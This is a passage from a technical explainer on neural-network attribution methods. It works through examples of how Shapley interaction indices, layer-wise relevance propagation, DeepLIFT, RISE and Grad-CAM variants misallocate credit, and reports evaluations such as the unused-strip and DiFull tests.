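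Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed an index whose scores add up to the correct total. The analyst chooses a maximum set size, called the order. Each set below that size gets its own effect, and the effect of any set above it is divided equally among that set's subsets of the maximum size. At order two, single inputs in the three-way AND score 0 and each of the three pairs scores 1/3. These scores add up to 1, but they credit pairs that have no effect by themselves. The function (x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3)/3, which contains only pairs, gets the same scores. An order of three would distinguish the two functions.

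Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, treat all such indices as rules for distributing the same raw material. Their synergy function for a set S is the piece g(S) from the earlier proof, which equals the Harsanyi dividend at the actual input. They prove that this is the only way to score every possible set that meets four conditions:

- the scores sum to the output change;
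- a set that contains an unused input scores zero;
- adding a function that gives a set a score of zero leaves that set's score unchanged;
- a set scores zero if the output stays constant whenever only its members differ from the baseline.

An index of limited order can't report synergies among more inputs than its order, so it needs a rule for allocating them. If the index is linear, completeness and the axiom about unused inputs again amount to complete allocation and no unrelated allocation, but each synergy is now divided among subsets of its set instead of single inputs. A further axiom requires a synergy to stay with its own set if that set is small enough to report.

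Some complete methods violate that last axiom. Applying the Shapley value twice, first to the model and then to the resulting scores, produces scores for pairs. For x1·x2, this recursive Shapley index gives the pair 1/2 and each input 1/4. The total is correct, but the index credits half of a pure interaction to the two inputs as independent effects. Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients twice, makes the same split. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn correct both methods by assigning the small synergies directly and using the recursive rule only for the large ones.

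Faith-Shap, from Tsai and colleagues, returns to regression. It fits a formula with terms up to the chosen order, using KernelSHAP's weights and its exact match at both ends. The scores of the three-way AND differ a good deal between the methods:

| Index of order two | Each input | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
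| recursive Shapley | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (equal weights, free intercept) | −1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The negative scores are corrections in a formula that has to stay near 0 for one and two inputs and reach 1 for three. They do not mean that any input lowers the output. Faith-Shap predicts 1/6 when two inputs are present, while the Shapley-Taylor scores would predict 1/3, so Faith-Shap is more accurate as a formula. But someone who reads its coefficients as credit would conclude that each input to an AND lowers its output.

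Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any index is best for every purpose. They suggest indices like Shapley-Taylor for finding strong interactions of one particular size, and recursive indices for giving weight to all sizes up to a limit. For continuous inputs they prefer gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients, which divides a product among its inputs in proportion to their exponents instead of equally. They also propose a similar gradient index for pairs, Sum of Powers, which gives 3/8 of x1²·x2·x3 to each pair that includes x1 and 1/4 to the remaining pair.

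A correctly defined score can still produce unusable estimates. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (2020), tested several methods on functions of 40 inputs with known interactions. One function contained two ANDs of twenty inputs each, with ten inputs in common. The test measured how often a method ranked an interacting pair above a non-interacting one, where guessing gives 0.50. On that function, the Shapley interaction index scored 0.50 and Shapley-Taylor 0.55, although both scored 1.0 on products of two inputs.

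The exact Shapley interaction index would have ranked these pairs perfectly, because it gives every pair inside a twenty-input AND 1/19 of the AND's effect and every unrelated pair 0. The failure must therefore come from estimation, because random contexts almost never contain all eighteen other inputs. Tsang and colleagues measured each pair in two contexts, with all other inputs present and with all of them absent, and scored 1.0. The test suits their method, because they built the functions around interactions that appear in those contexts. The method assumes that no interaction among more than three inputs requires some of them at their actual values and others at the baseline.

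### One group, several scores

Tsang and colleagues also object to using an interaction effect as a pair's score. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower the sentiment score of a film review by 1 when alone, and lower it by 1.2 together. The interaction effect is +0.8 because the words are partly redundant, but a reader who sees a positive score for "bad, awful" may think the classifier has misread the phrase. Their method instead reports −1.2, the output change that the pair produces by itself. This measures the pair's total contribution rather than the interaction between its words.

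The Shapley value can score a pair of inputs in two natural ways, and the results conflict. In the three-way AND, two inputs scored separately get 1/3 each, or 2/3 together. If the analyst merges them into one input, the pair gets 1/2, and the third input's score rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The function and the output are the same in both cases. The scores differ because the merged pair counts as one input instead of two.

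This matters whenever the analyst has to choose the units. A language model may process "raining" as two tokens and "cats" as one. If a joint effect requires all three tokens, scoring tokens gives "raining" twice the credit of "cats", while scoring words gives them equal credit. Both requirements hold either way, because they take the choice of inputs as given.

The Banzhaf value avoids the conflict for pairs. In the three-way AND, each input scores 1/4, and merging two inputs into one gives a score of 1/2, the sum of their separate scores. This property, called 2-efficiency, does not extend to larger groups. The three separate scores sum to 3/4, but merging all three inputs gives a score of 1.

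Zheng and colleagues argue that one should accept the conflict as a fact about the model instead of forcing it away. In their account, it arises from interactions that involve some members of a group but not others. They define the score of a group S as

φ(S) = Σ (|S|/|T|) · I(T),

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain the whole group, and I(T) is the interaction effect of T. The members' Shapley values then sum to φ(S) plus a conflict term, which comes entirely from the sets that contain only part of the group.

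| Group | Sum of members' Shapley values | Shapley value after merging | Zheng and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| two inputs of the three-way AND | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| desk and lamp in the study room | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| book and desk in the study room | 4.33 | 4 | 1.33 |
| both inputs of x1 + x2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The explanation does not account for the first two rows. No interaction in these functions contains only part of the group, so the conflict term is zero, yet merging still changes the score. The new score agrees with the members' Shapley values because it is defined to credit a group in proportion to its size, which removes the difference between 2/3 and 1/2 without explaining it.

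In the last row, two independent inputs that produce the whole output get a group score of 0. The score measures what the members contribute as a unit, so it is unsuitable as a group's share of the output. It can still help decide whether a group is a sensible unit, which is the question Zheng and colleagues want to answer.

The score also depends on how we describe the interactions. Zheng and colleagues allow OR interactions, which are active if any member is present, alongside the usual AND interactions, and choose the mixture with the smallest total strength. The smoke alarm with two detectors is then a single OR interaction of +1, and the pair scores 1. With AND interactions alone, the pair scores −1, although the individual Shapley values are the same in both descriptions.

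To judge a proposed group, Zheng and colleagues compute the fraction of its members' total interaction strength that comes from sets containing the whole group. They trained networks to imitate 20 functions with known interactions. The fraction averaged 0.95 for groups that the interactions always included whole, 0.59 for groups they sometimes split, and 0.01 for groups they never included whole. This shows that the networks learned the intended functions and that the measure recovers them.

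There is less evidence from language. In a film review, BERT-large scored 0.74 on this measure for the phrase "mesmerizing performances" and 0.43 for "rivaling blair", which cuts the title "Blair Witch" in two. The natural phrase scored higher, as expected, but even the badly chosen pair got 43% of its interaction strength from sets that contained both words, so the measure does not provide an obvious threshold for merging.

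## Rules that pass credit backward through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes scores using the network's own connections, whereas fitting a formula to masked inputs treats the model as a black box. LRP assigns the output to the output unit as credit, divides this credit among the units that feed into it, and repeats the division layer by layer until the credit reaches the inputs. A single backward pass gives every score. The scores depend on the rule for dividing the credit at each unit.

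### Dividing the credit of one unit

A typical unit computes

y = σ(z1 + z2 + … + zn + s),

where z(i) is the contribution of input i (its value times its weight), s is the bias and σ is the activation function. If the unit holds credit R, the basic LRP rule gives input i

R · z(i) / (z1 + … + zn + s).

An input that feeds several units receives the sum of the credit from each of them. LRP-ε also moves the denominator slightly away from zero, so that the division never fails.

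Suppose the contributions are 5, −1 and −1, the bias is zero, and the activation function squares the sum. Real networks rarely use squaring, but it makes the interaction effects easy to see. The output is 3² = 9, and the basic rule gives the inputs 15, −3 and −3, which are also their Shapley values.

The basic rule becomes unstable when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because it then divides by a very small number. LRP-αβ avoids this by handling the two groups separately. The positive contributions share αR and the negative ones share −βR, each in proportion to its size. Setting α − β = 1 keeps the total at R. With α = 2 and β = 1, the three inputs score 18, −4.5 and −4.5.

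Deep Taylor decomposition uses α = 1 and β = 0 for layers that follow a ReLU, so inputs with positive contributions share all the credit. In the example, the scores are 9, 0 and 0.

### How the wrong input gets the credit

Multiplying out (5 − 1 − 1)² gives three independent effects and three interaction effects:

| Effect | Size | Shapley shares | Deep Taylor shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| first input alone | 25 | 25, 0, 0 | 25, 0, 0 |
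| second input alone | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| third input alone | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | −10 | −5, −5, 0 | −10, 0, 0 |
| first and third | −10 | −5, 0, −5 | −10, 0, 0 |
| second and third | 2 | 0, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| total | 9 | 15, −3, −3 | 9, 0, 0 |

Giving the first input full credit for both −10 effects is permissible because it belongs to both pairs. But its score also includes 4 points from effects that don't involve it: 2 from the interaction between the other two inputs and 1 from each of their independent effects.

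Neither simple check detects this. The scores sum to 9, as completeness requires, and the dummy property does not apply because the output depends on all three inputs.

Deng and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any activation function that has a suitable Taylor series. Let P be the sum of the positive contributions and Q the sum of the negative ones. The output change is then a sum of constant multiples of P^k · Q^m. Deep Taylor gives a positively contributing input i the fraction z(i)/P of every term. If k is at least 1, this share is proportional to z(i) · P^(k−1) · Q^m. Every product in its expansion contains input i, so the credit comes only from effects that involve it. If k is 0, the term comes entirely from the negatively contributing inputs, but the rule still divides it among the positive ones.

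In the example, P is 5 and Q is −2, so the output is P² + 2PQ + Q² = 25 − 20 + 4, and the misplaced 4 is the Q² term.

LRP-αβ with a nonzero β also makes the error in the other direction. With α = 2 and β = 1, the first input receives 8 points from effects it has no part in, twice as many as under Deep Taylor. The other two inputs each receive −12.5 from the first input's independent effect of 25. The shares of each effect still sum to that effect, so both methods satisfy complete allocation.

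Under Deep Taylor, the amount of credit a unit misplaces depends on its activation function. This amount is σ(Q + s) − σ(s), the output change that the negative contributions would cause by themselves. For a ReLU unit with no bias, it is zero because ReLU returns 0 for any negative sum. With a bias of 1 and the same three contributions, it is ReLU(−1) − ReLU(1) = −1, so the first input's score is 1 lower because of the other two.

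### Two layers are enough

Deep Taylor can credit an unused input even in a network of ReLU units without biases, where no single unit misplaces any credit. Take two non-negative inputs, such as pixel brightnesses, and let

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x2), y = ReLU(h1 − h2).

The output always equals x1, because h2 subtracts what x2 adds to h1. With both inputs at 1, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and y is 1.

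The basic rule gives h1 a credit of 2 and h2 a credit of −1. It splits the 2 equally between x1 and x2 and passes the −1 to x2, so x1 ends up with 1 and x2 with 0. Deep Taylor gives h1 all the credit, 1, and h2 none, so x1 and x2 end up with 1/2 each. At the output unit, giving h1 all the credit satisfies both requirements, since h1's independent effect is 2 and its interaction effect with h2 is −1. But Deep Taylor discards h2's negative credit, which was the only sign that h2 cancels the effect of x2.

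### Maps that ignore the later layers

In a deep network, dropping negative credit at every layer makes it hard for the scores to reflect what the later layers compute. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) explains this with matrices. For a given input, applying Deep Taylor's rule at one layer amounts to multiplying the credit vector by a matrix of non-negative fractions, and applying it across several layers amounts to multiplying by the product of those matrices.

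Suppose each layer has two units. The rule divides the first unit's credit 70/30 between the two units below it, and the second unit's credit 40/60. The table shows how much of the total reaches the first of the two units at the bottom:

| Layers passed | All credit starts at the first unit | All credit starts at the second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

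After five layers, it makes almost no difference which unit held the credit at the top. The matrix product is nearly a rank-one matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of one fixed vector. Later layers can then only change the scale or sign of the map, and a change of scale is invisible because software usually normalises attribution maps before displaying them.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges in this way if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Geometrically, each multiplication keeps the columns inside the cone spanned by the previous columns, and the cone narrows to a single direction. Negative entries can take a column outside the cone, so the proof does not cover the basic rule.

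The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many layers, so its relevance to real networks depends on how fast the matrix product converges. In simulations using random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers, products of positive matrices converged to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers can converge more slowly because each unit receives input from only part of the image. If the filters do not overlap, convergence happens separately at each location, and later layers can still change how much credit each location gets.

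### Experiments on image classifiers

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, the deeper ResNet-50 and a six-layer network on 200 validation images. They compared the attribution map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. Methods with the convergence problem had SSIM values very close to 1, while the other methods had values between 0.4 and 0.8.

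For one image of a Persian cat and a King Charles spaniel, LRP-αβ with β = 0 produced almost indistinguishable maps for "cat" and "dog" on VGG-16.

The second test was a model-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. It replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer, and checks whether the map changes. The methods split into the same two groups as before. Maps from the first group stayed nearly the same even with some of the convolutional layers randomised.

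In a third test, Sixt and colleagues kept the weights unchanged but replaced the credit at the final layer with random vectors, five per image. They passed these vectors backward and measured their cosine similarity at each earlier layer. A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. All the methods with modified backward rules except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule reached at least 0.99. For Deep Taylor's rule, the median exceeded 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

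Together these tests show that the maps contain little information about the class they are supposed to explain. The tests do not measure how much credit goes to uninvolved inputs. The dog's pixels may affect the "cat" score, for example by lowering it, so some of the credit they receive could be legitimate.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that users had not noticed the problem sooner because images in standard datasets usually show one object, so a map that highlights the most prominent object looks right for the predicted class. They also note that the problem matters less for some tasks. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local low-level features may be enough to predict the disease, and there is no competing object for the map to highlight by mistake.

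### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation, an older method for making saliency maps, computes an ordinary gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. In the two-layer example, this removes the negative gradient at h2. Both inputs then score 1, although the true slopes are 1 and 0. The method therefore credits an unused input, and the scores sum to 2 instead of 1.

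Adebayo and colleagues reported that guided backpropagation failed their randomisation test. In the same year, Nie, Zhang and Patel argued on theoretical grounds that the method partly reconstructs the input image instead of explaining the decision. A ReLU unit is active only if its weights point roughly in the same direction as the input. Guided backpropagation adds up the weights of many active units using only positive multipliers, which gives a vector close to the input. An ordinary gradient also uses negative multipliers, so much of this common direction cancels.

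*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extends this explanation to LRP-αβ with β = 0, Deep Taylor and RectGrad, a variant that discards weak connections. All these methods filter out terms that would reduce the agreement between the credit and the activations. The paper proves that, in a network with random weights and one sufficiently wide hidden layer, the map is approximately proportional to the input. This explains how a map can look meaningful even for an untrained network, but the theorem does not establish how closely the map follows the input in a trained network with many layers.

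Deep Taylor also had its own theoretical justification. Its derivation expands each unit's credit around a root point, a setting of the previous layer where the credit is zero. Sixt and colleagues recommended re-examining this derivation, and Sixt and Landgraf did so in 2022. They found that the method reduces to Gradient×Input if the root points stay constant near the input, and that the theory can justify any explanation if the root points vary with the input.

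### Mixing rules and subtracting maps

A common remedy is to use different rules in different parts of the network. A typical combination applies the basic rule to the final dense layers, where every unit connects to every unit of the previous layer, and LRP-αβ to the convolutional layers. Credit can then be negative in the dense layers, so their weights still affect the scores.

Sixt and colleagues found that this helped only partly. On VGG-16, randomising the weights now changed the map, but mainly by making whole regions brighter or darker. The fine detail within each region stayed the same, because convergence began as soon as the backward pass reached the convolutional layers. On ResNet-50, the combination did not prevent convergence across the whole image. That network averages its last feature map over all locations, so each location starts with the same gradient vector. Its late convolutional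 layers are also only 7 by 7 units, so a few filters can connect most locations.

A larger β keeps more negative credit. With α = 5 and β = 4, LRP-αβ converged less on VGG-16, but the maps were noisier and it still converged considerably on ResNet-50.

Contrastive versions of these methods subtract the map for the other classes from the map for the chosen class. This removes what the two maps share and makes the result more specific to the chosen class. But it leaves the backward rule in the earlier layers unchanged, so the difference may contain little detail.

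The choice of rules can make a large practical difference. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) reports that LRP can locate the relevant part of an image better than every other method tested, but only if the analyst chooses the rules and their parameters carefully. The results also depend on the network's architecture and on how its function is written. A good result for one combination of rules is therefore weak evidence for LRP as a whole.

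### Is the randomisation test fair?

Binder and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, challenge the test itself. According to Zheng, Sang and Xu's summary, they argue that randomising a network from the top down tends to preserve the scale of its activations, so units with large activations continue to make large contributions. A bright edge that strongly activates an early layer can therefore remain prominent in the map after the later weights have changed. Binder and colleagues also found that randomisation tests rank attribution methods differently from tests that remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure the effect on the output.

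This objection weakens any conclusion drawn only from the similarity of maps before and after randomisation. It matters less for the other evidence from Sixt and colleagues. Their comparison between classes and their test with random credit vectors both leave the trained weights unchanged, and the rank-one theorem does not depend on any randomisation test.

Sixt and colleagues found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that left guided backpropagation's maps unchanged when the test randomised early layers. They also found that randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a map, so they compared each new map with both the original and its inverse and reported the higher similarity. Later researchers have pointed out that the test's outcome can depend on the model's task and on any processing of the maps before comparison.

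Tests that remove pixels also have limits. Removing a pixel can produce an image unlike anything in the training data. Retraining the model after each removal avoids this problem, but Sixt and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment that did this, both Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking. That test therefore did not distinguish a method with the convergence problem from one without it.

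### Recent advice

Zheng, Sang and Xu argue that users have misread these maps. They think a map from a method that filters out negative terms represents the input information that the model uses, not a score for each input. They suggest comparing such maps across layers to trace how this information changes, and feeding the maps back into the model to see how it responds. This use is defensible, but it means no longer treating each number as a share of the output. The two requirements would then not apply, and it would also be wrong to read the score of 9 in the squaring example as the first input's contribution.

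Sarpong and Commey still interpret the scores as shares, and they ask researchers to report the assumptions behind them. They treat the conservation rule, which determines what quantity a method passes backward and preserves, as one of five choices that define an attribution. Since "LRP" alone could give the first input in the squaring example a score of 15, 18 or 9, a useful report has to include the rule and the values of α and β for each layer. These details make the result reproducible, but they don't correct an unsuitable rule.

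### Why DeepLIFT passes for one unit

DeepLIFT compares every activation with its value at the baseline. Its Rescale rule divides the change in a unit's output among its inputs in proportion to the change in each input's contribution, including negative changes. With a baseline of zero, the squaring example again gives scores of 15, −3 and −3.

Deng and colleagues prove that, for a single unit, Rescale divides credit the same way as Integrated Gradients. All the inputs affect the unit through one weighted sum, so at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input, the slope of the activation function multiplies all their contributions by the same number. Averaging over the line keeps the proportions of the contributions unchanged, and Rescale uses these same proportions. For a single unit, Rescale therefore allocates each effect completely and only to the inputs involved.

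The RevealCancel rule separates positive and negative contributions, as LRP-αβ does, but avoids its error. It treats the two groups as players and gives each its Shapley value. In the squaring example, adding the positive group raises the output from 0 to 25 if it comes first, and from 4 to 9 if it comes second, for an average of 15. Adding the negative group raises the output from 0 to 4 if it comes first and lowers it from 25 to 9 if it comes second, for an average of −6. Each negative input gets half of this, or −3. The 4 points that the negative inputs produce by themselves are credited to the negative group.

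DeepLIFT also lets positive and negative credit affect each other as they move backward. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, the modified version converged like the other methods. The experiment supports their explanation that negative credit prevents the convergence, but it does not show that DeepLIFT divides interaction effects correctly across a whole network.

### From one unit to a whole network

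With one hidden layer and an output that is a weighted sum of the hidden units, Rescale still equals Integrated Gradients, because both methods add up the shares from the hidden units. With more hidden layers, the two can differ, because multiplying average slopes layer by layer does not generally give the average slope of the whole network.

Suppose two networks both return the largest of a, b and 1. The baseline is a = b = 0 and the input is a = 3 and b = 2, so the output rises from 1 to 3. The first network finds the larger of a and b, then compares it with 1. The second finds the larger of b and 1, then compares it with a. Both compute the larger of two numbers u and v as v + ReLU(u − v).

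| Network | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| compares a and b first | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| compares b and 1 first | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| first network minus second | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The first two networks compute the same function, but Rescale divides the output change differently in each. Rescale therefore lacks what Sarpong and Commey call implementation invariance, which requires networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions.

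The last row shows a more serious failure. This network returns 0 for every input, so neither a nor b affects the output, but Rescale gives them scores of 0.5 and −0.5. These scores sum to 0, so completeness still holds. The scores violate the dummy property, but this is easy to see only because the example makes it obvious that the inputs have no effect. In a trained network, an analyst would first have to establish which inputs cannot affect the output.

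## Credit for image regions the model cannot use

In most trained networks, it is hard to establish which inputs have no effect. With image classifiers, researchers can ensure that some inputs have none by cutting every connection between part of the image and the output. Each pixel in that part is then an unused input, and any credit it receives is unrelated allocation. Several popular heat-map methods still give these pixels credit, and examples with a few pixels can show why.

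### Patches and random masks

Covering a single pixel rarely changes a classifier's output, so researchers usually cover a square patch instead. They record how far the output falls and assign that number to every pixel in the patch. Then they slide the patch across the image and average the numbers wherever patches overlap.

For example, a model might receive a row of four pixels and return only the first, f = x1. Changing all four pixels from a baseline of zero to 1 changes the output by 1.

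| Patches covered in turn | pixel 1 | pixel 2 | pixel 3 | pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 3–4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Pixel 2 gets credit only because it shares a patch with pixel 1. With non-overlapping patches of 16 by 16 pixels, if the model used one pixel in a patch, the other 255 would get the same score. The scores are correct for patches, since covering the first patch lowers the output by 1. If each patch counts as one input, the procedure is ordinary single-input occlusion, which never credits an uninvolved input. The error comes from reading a patch's score as the score of a pixel, and the misplaced credit can't spread further than the width of a patch.

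RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, has no such limit. It runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the image and scores each pixel by the average output over the copies in which that pixel is visible. Suppose each mask keeps every pixel with probability 1/2, independently of the others. For f = x1, the first pixel scores 1, because the output is 1 whenever that pixel is visible. Every other pixel scores 0.5, because the first pixel is visible in half of the copies that show the other pixel. In an image of 100 pixels, the scores sum to 50.5.

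The same thing happens with joint effects. If an effect requires k pixels, each of them gets 1/2^(k−1) of it, and every other pixel gets half as much, 1/2^k. Subtracting the average output over the copies in which the pixel is hidden would remove this error, because the result is the Banzhaf value, which is 0 for a pixel the model ignores. Rescaling the map so that its lowest score becomes 0 also removes a constant surplus.

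Neither correction removes sampling noise. Suppose the output is 1 when at least half of 100 particular pixels are visible and 0 otherwise, and the model ignores the rest of the image. A used pixel's exact score is only 0.04 higher than an ignored pixel's. With 1,000 masks, any given pixel is visible in about 500, and the typical sampling error in its score is 0.02. Some ignored pixels will therefore score higher than some used ones.

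### One weight for a whole channel

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps inside a convolutional network, usually those in the last convolutional layer. Each feature map, or channel, is a grid of numbers showing how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM averages the output's gradient over all the places in a channel to get that channel's weight. It then adds up the weighted channels, sets negative totals to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

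Averaging discards the information about which places the rest of the network uses. Take one channel with two places, and let the output be twice the activation at the first place:

| Place | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM score | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| second | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| total | | | 7 | 8 |

The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM returns the activations unchanged. The second place scores 3 although it has no effect on the output, and it would rank first if the activations were 3 and 4 instead. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives the second place a score of 0, and the scores add up to the output of 8. Draelos and Carin (2020) proposed this method, HiResCAM, as a replacement for Grad-CAM in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*.

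The error comes from using a single weight per channel, not from the gradient. AblationCAM uses no gradients. It sets a whole channel to zero and uses the relative fall in the output as the channel's weight. In the example, the output falls from 8 to 0, so the weight is 1 and the scores are again 4 and 3.

The table of fourteen methods marks Grad-CAM as free of unrelated allocation, which can't be right for this network. The mark is correct for a network that uses global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before classifying. The gradient is then the same everywhere in a channel, so averaging the gradient changes nothing.

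### A classifier with an unused strip

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested a trained network of realistic size. They removed the last max-pooling layer from VGG16, which left a 14 by 14 final feature map. They then permanently zeroed all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of this map to the first dense layer.

The remaining five rows still depend on pixels below them, because each convolution combines neighbouring positions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced these dependencies back to the image and found that the bottom 54 of its 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output. The masked network nevertheless reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.0% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask.

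They built two sets of 100 test images, each with one image per animal class. For STACK-MIX, they pasted the bottom strip of one photograph under the upper part of another from the same class. For STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on another of the same kind, then cropped the picture so that the lower animal was mostly inside the unused strip. Both sets are demanding tests because channels that respond to the upper animal will probably respond to the lower one too.

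To measure how much of a map lies in the strip, Taimeskhanov and colleagues took the square root of the sum of squared scores there and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. The table gives the averages, multiplied by 100.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| GradCAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
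| GradCAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A uniform map would score 49 although the strip covers only 24% of the image, so these figures are not percentages of the credit. A map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its summed squares in the strip. Most of the methods scored lower than a uniform map would, and EigenCAM scored slightly higher, but the correct score is zero. All the methods that failed apply one weight to a whole channel.

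Training is not necessary for the failure. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analysed an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer, in which the linear weights for the lower half of the map are zero. All the other weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If the network has V filters and V is greater than 20, the expected GradCAM score at any place is at least

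(V − 20)/√V · √(h'w'/(16π)) · τ²/(hw) · ‖m‖.

Here h and w are the feature map's height and width before pooling, h' and w' are its height and width after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the square root of the summed squared brightness values in the image patch under the filter. The bound is positive wherever that patch is not entirely black, and is the same for the used and the unused half.

The expectation is positive because GradCAM sets negative totals to zero. The channel weights in this network are random with mean zero, so the scores average zero before that step and above zero after it. The theorem shows that GradCAM does not distinguish between the two halves at initialisation, but it does not imply that every map highlights the unused half.

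### What HiResCAM guarantees

HiResCAM scores zero in the strip because the masked weights make the gradient zero there. Draelos and Carin prove a stronger guarantee for networks that end in a single dense layer. There, the class score is a bias plus the sum of each final activation times its weight, and the gradient for each activation is its weight. The HiResCAM map therefore shows these products, summed over channels at each location. A linear layer has no interaction effects, so the map meets both requirements if we treat the locations as the inputs and zero activation as the baseline.

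In networks with several dense layers, HiResCAM is Gradient×Input applied to the feature map and has the same faults, including scores of zero where the output has levelled off. Draelos and Carin therefore claim no guarantee for these networks. A location in the feature map with no connection to the output still always scores zero.

The guarantee also applies to locations in the feature map, not to pixels. In the masked VGG16, the enlarged HiResCAM map is zero over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% is unusable. The other 37% appears blank even though it can still influence the output through the top five rows of the feature map. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires a faithful map to identify all regions that substantially influence the output and no others. HiResCAM does not credit the unusable strip here, but it may omit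 regions that the network uses.

For many common networks, the repair changes the map by at most a constant factor. Draelos and Carin prove that this holds for HiResCAM and Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer if the network applies global average pooling and then one dense layer, as ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet do. It also holds if more layers follow the pooling, since every position in a channel still receives the same gradient.

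This probably explains why *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) found negligible differences between the two methods on MobileNetV2. The paper attributes the agreement to the small 7 by 7 final feature map. But MobileNetV2 normally ends in global average pooling, and if it did here, the maps would agree at any size.

### Disconnected grid cells

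Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) applied the same idea to a wider range of methods in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They built on the Grid Pointing Game, an existing test that arranges images of different classes in a grid and measures the fraction of positive credit for one class that falls in the correct cell. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map of a two-by-two grid scores 0.25.

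In the original game, the network processes the whole grid, so a low score doesn't prove that the attribution method is wrong. If two cells contain different breeds of dog, features of one dog may raise the network's score for the other breed. Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity in a version called DiFull. They pass each image through the convolutional layers separately and give each cell its own copy of the classification layers. The output for the top-left cell then uses only features from the top-left image. Changing the other three images would not affect it, so any credit those cells receive for that output is wrong.

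DiFull is stricter than painting over the other cells because it cuts the connections from those cells. A grey patch is still an input, and its shape or position can affect the output. Rao and colleagues also put images of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells, to catch methods that highlight any object of the right class whether or not the network uses it.

They tested VGG11 and ResNet18 on images that the networks classified with at least 99% confidence, and produced 2,000 maps per method. Since Grad-CAM usually explains only the last few layers while gradient methods explain the whole network, they applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer.

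| Method | DiFull at the input | DiFull at the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| Layer-CAM, which combines gradients and activations place by place | near-perfect | near-perfect |
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM | very poor, with credit in all four cells | better, but with credit in both cells of the repeated class |
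| Occlusion with a sliding patch | near-perfect | slightly worse |
| RISE with 1,000 masks | noisy | noisy |

Grad-CAM and related methods did worse at the last layer on DiFull than on the original game, because only DiFull contains the repeated class. This happened even on ResNet18, which normally pools over the whole image. In DiFull, each copy of the classification layers pools over only one cell, so the gradient is no longer the same at every position. The failure therefore does not apply to Grad-CAM at the last layer of an unmodified ResNet18.

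Occlusion did well because covering a disconnected region does not change the output. Its only errors come from patches that straddle two cells. At the input, the patch is 16 pixels wide and each cell is 224 pixels wide, so few patches straddle cells. At the last layer of VGG11, the patch is 5 units wide and each cell is 14, so the errors affect a larger part of the map. Within the connected cell, patch occlusion still gives pixels credit for their neighbours' effects, but DiFull can't detect that.

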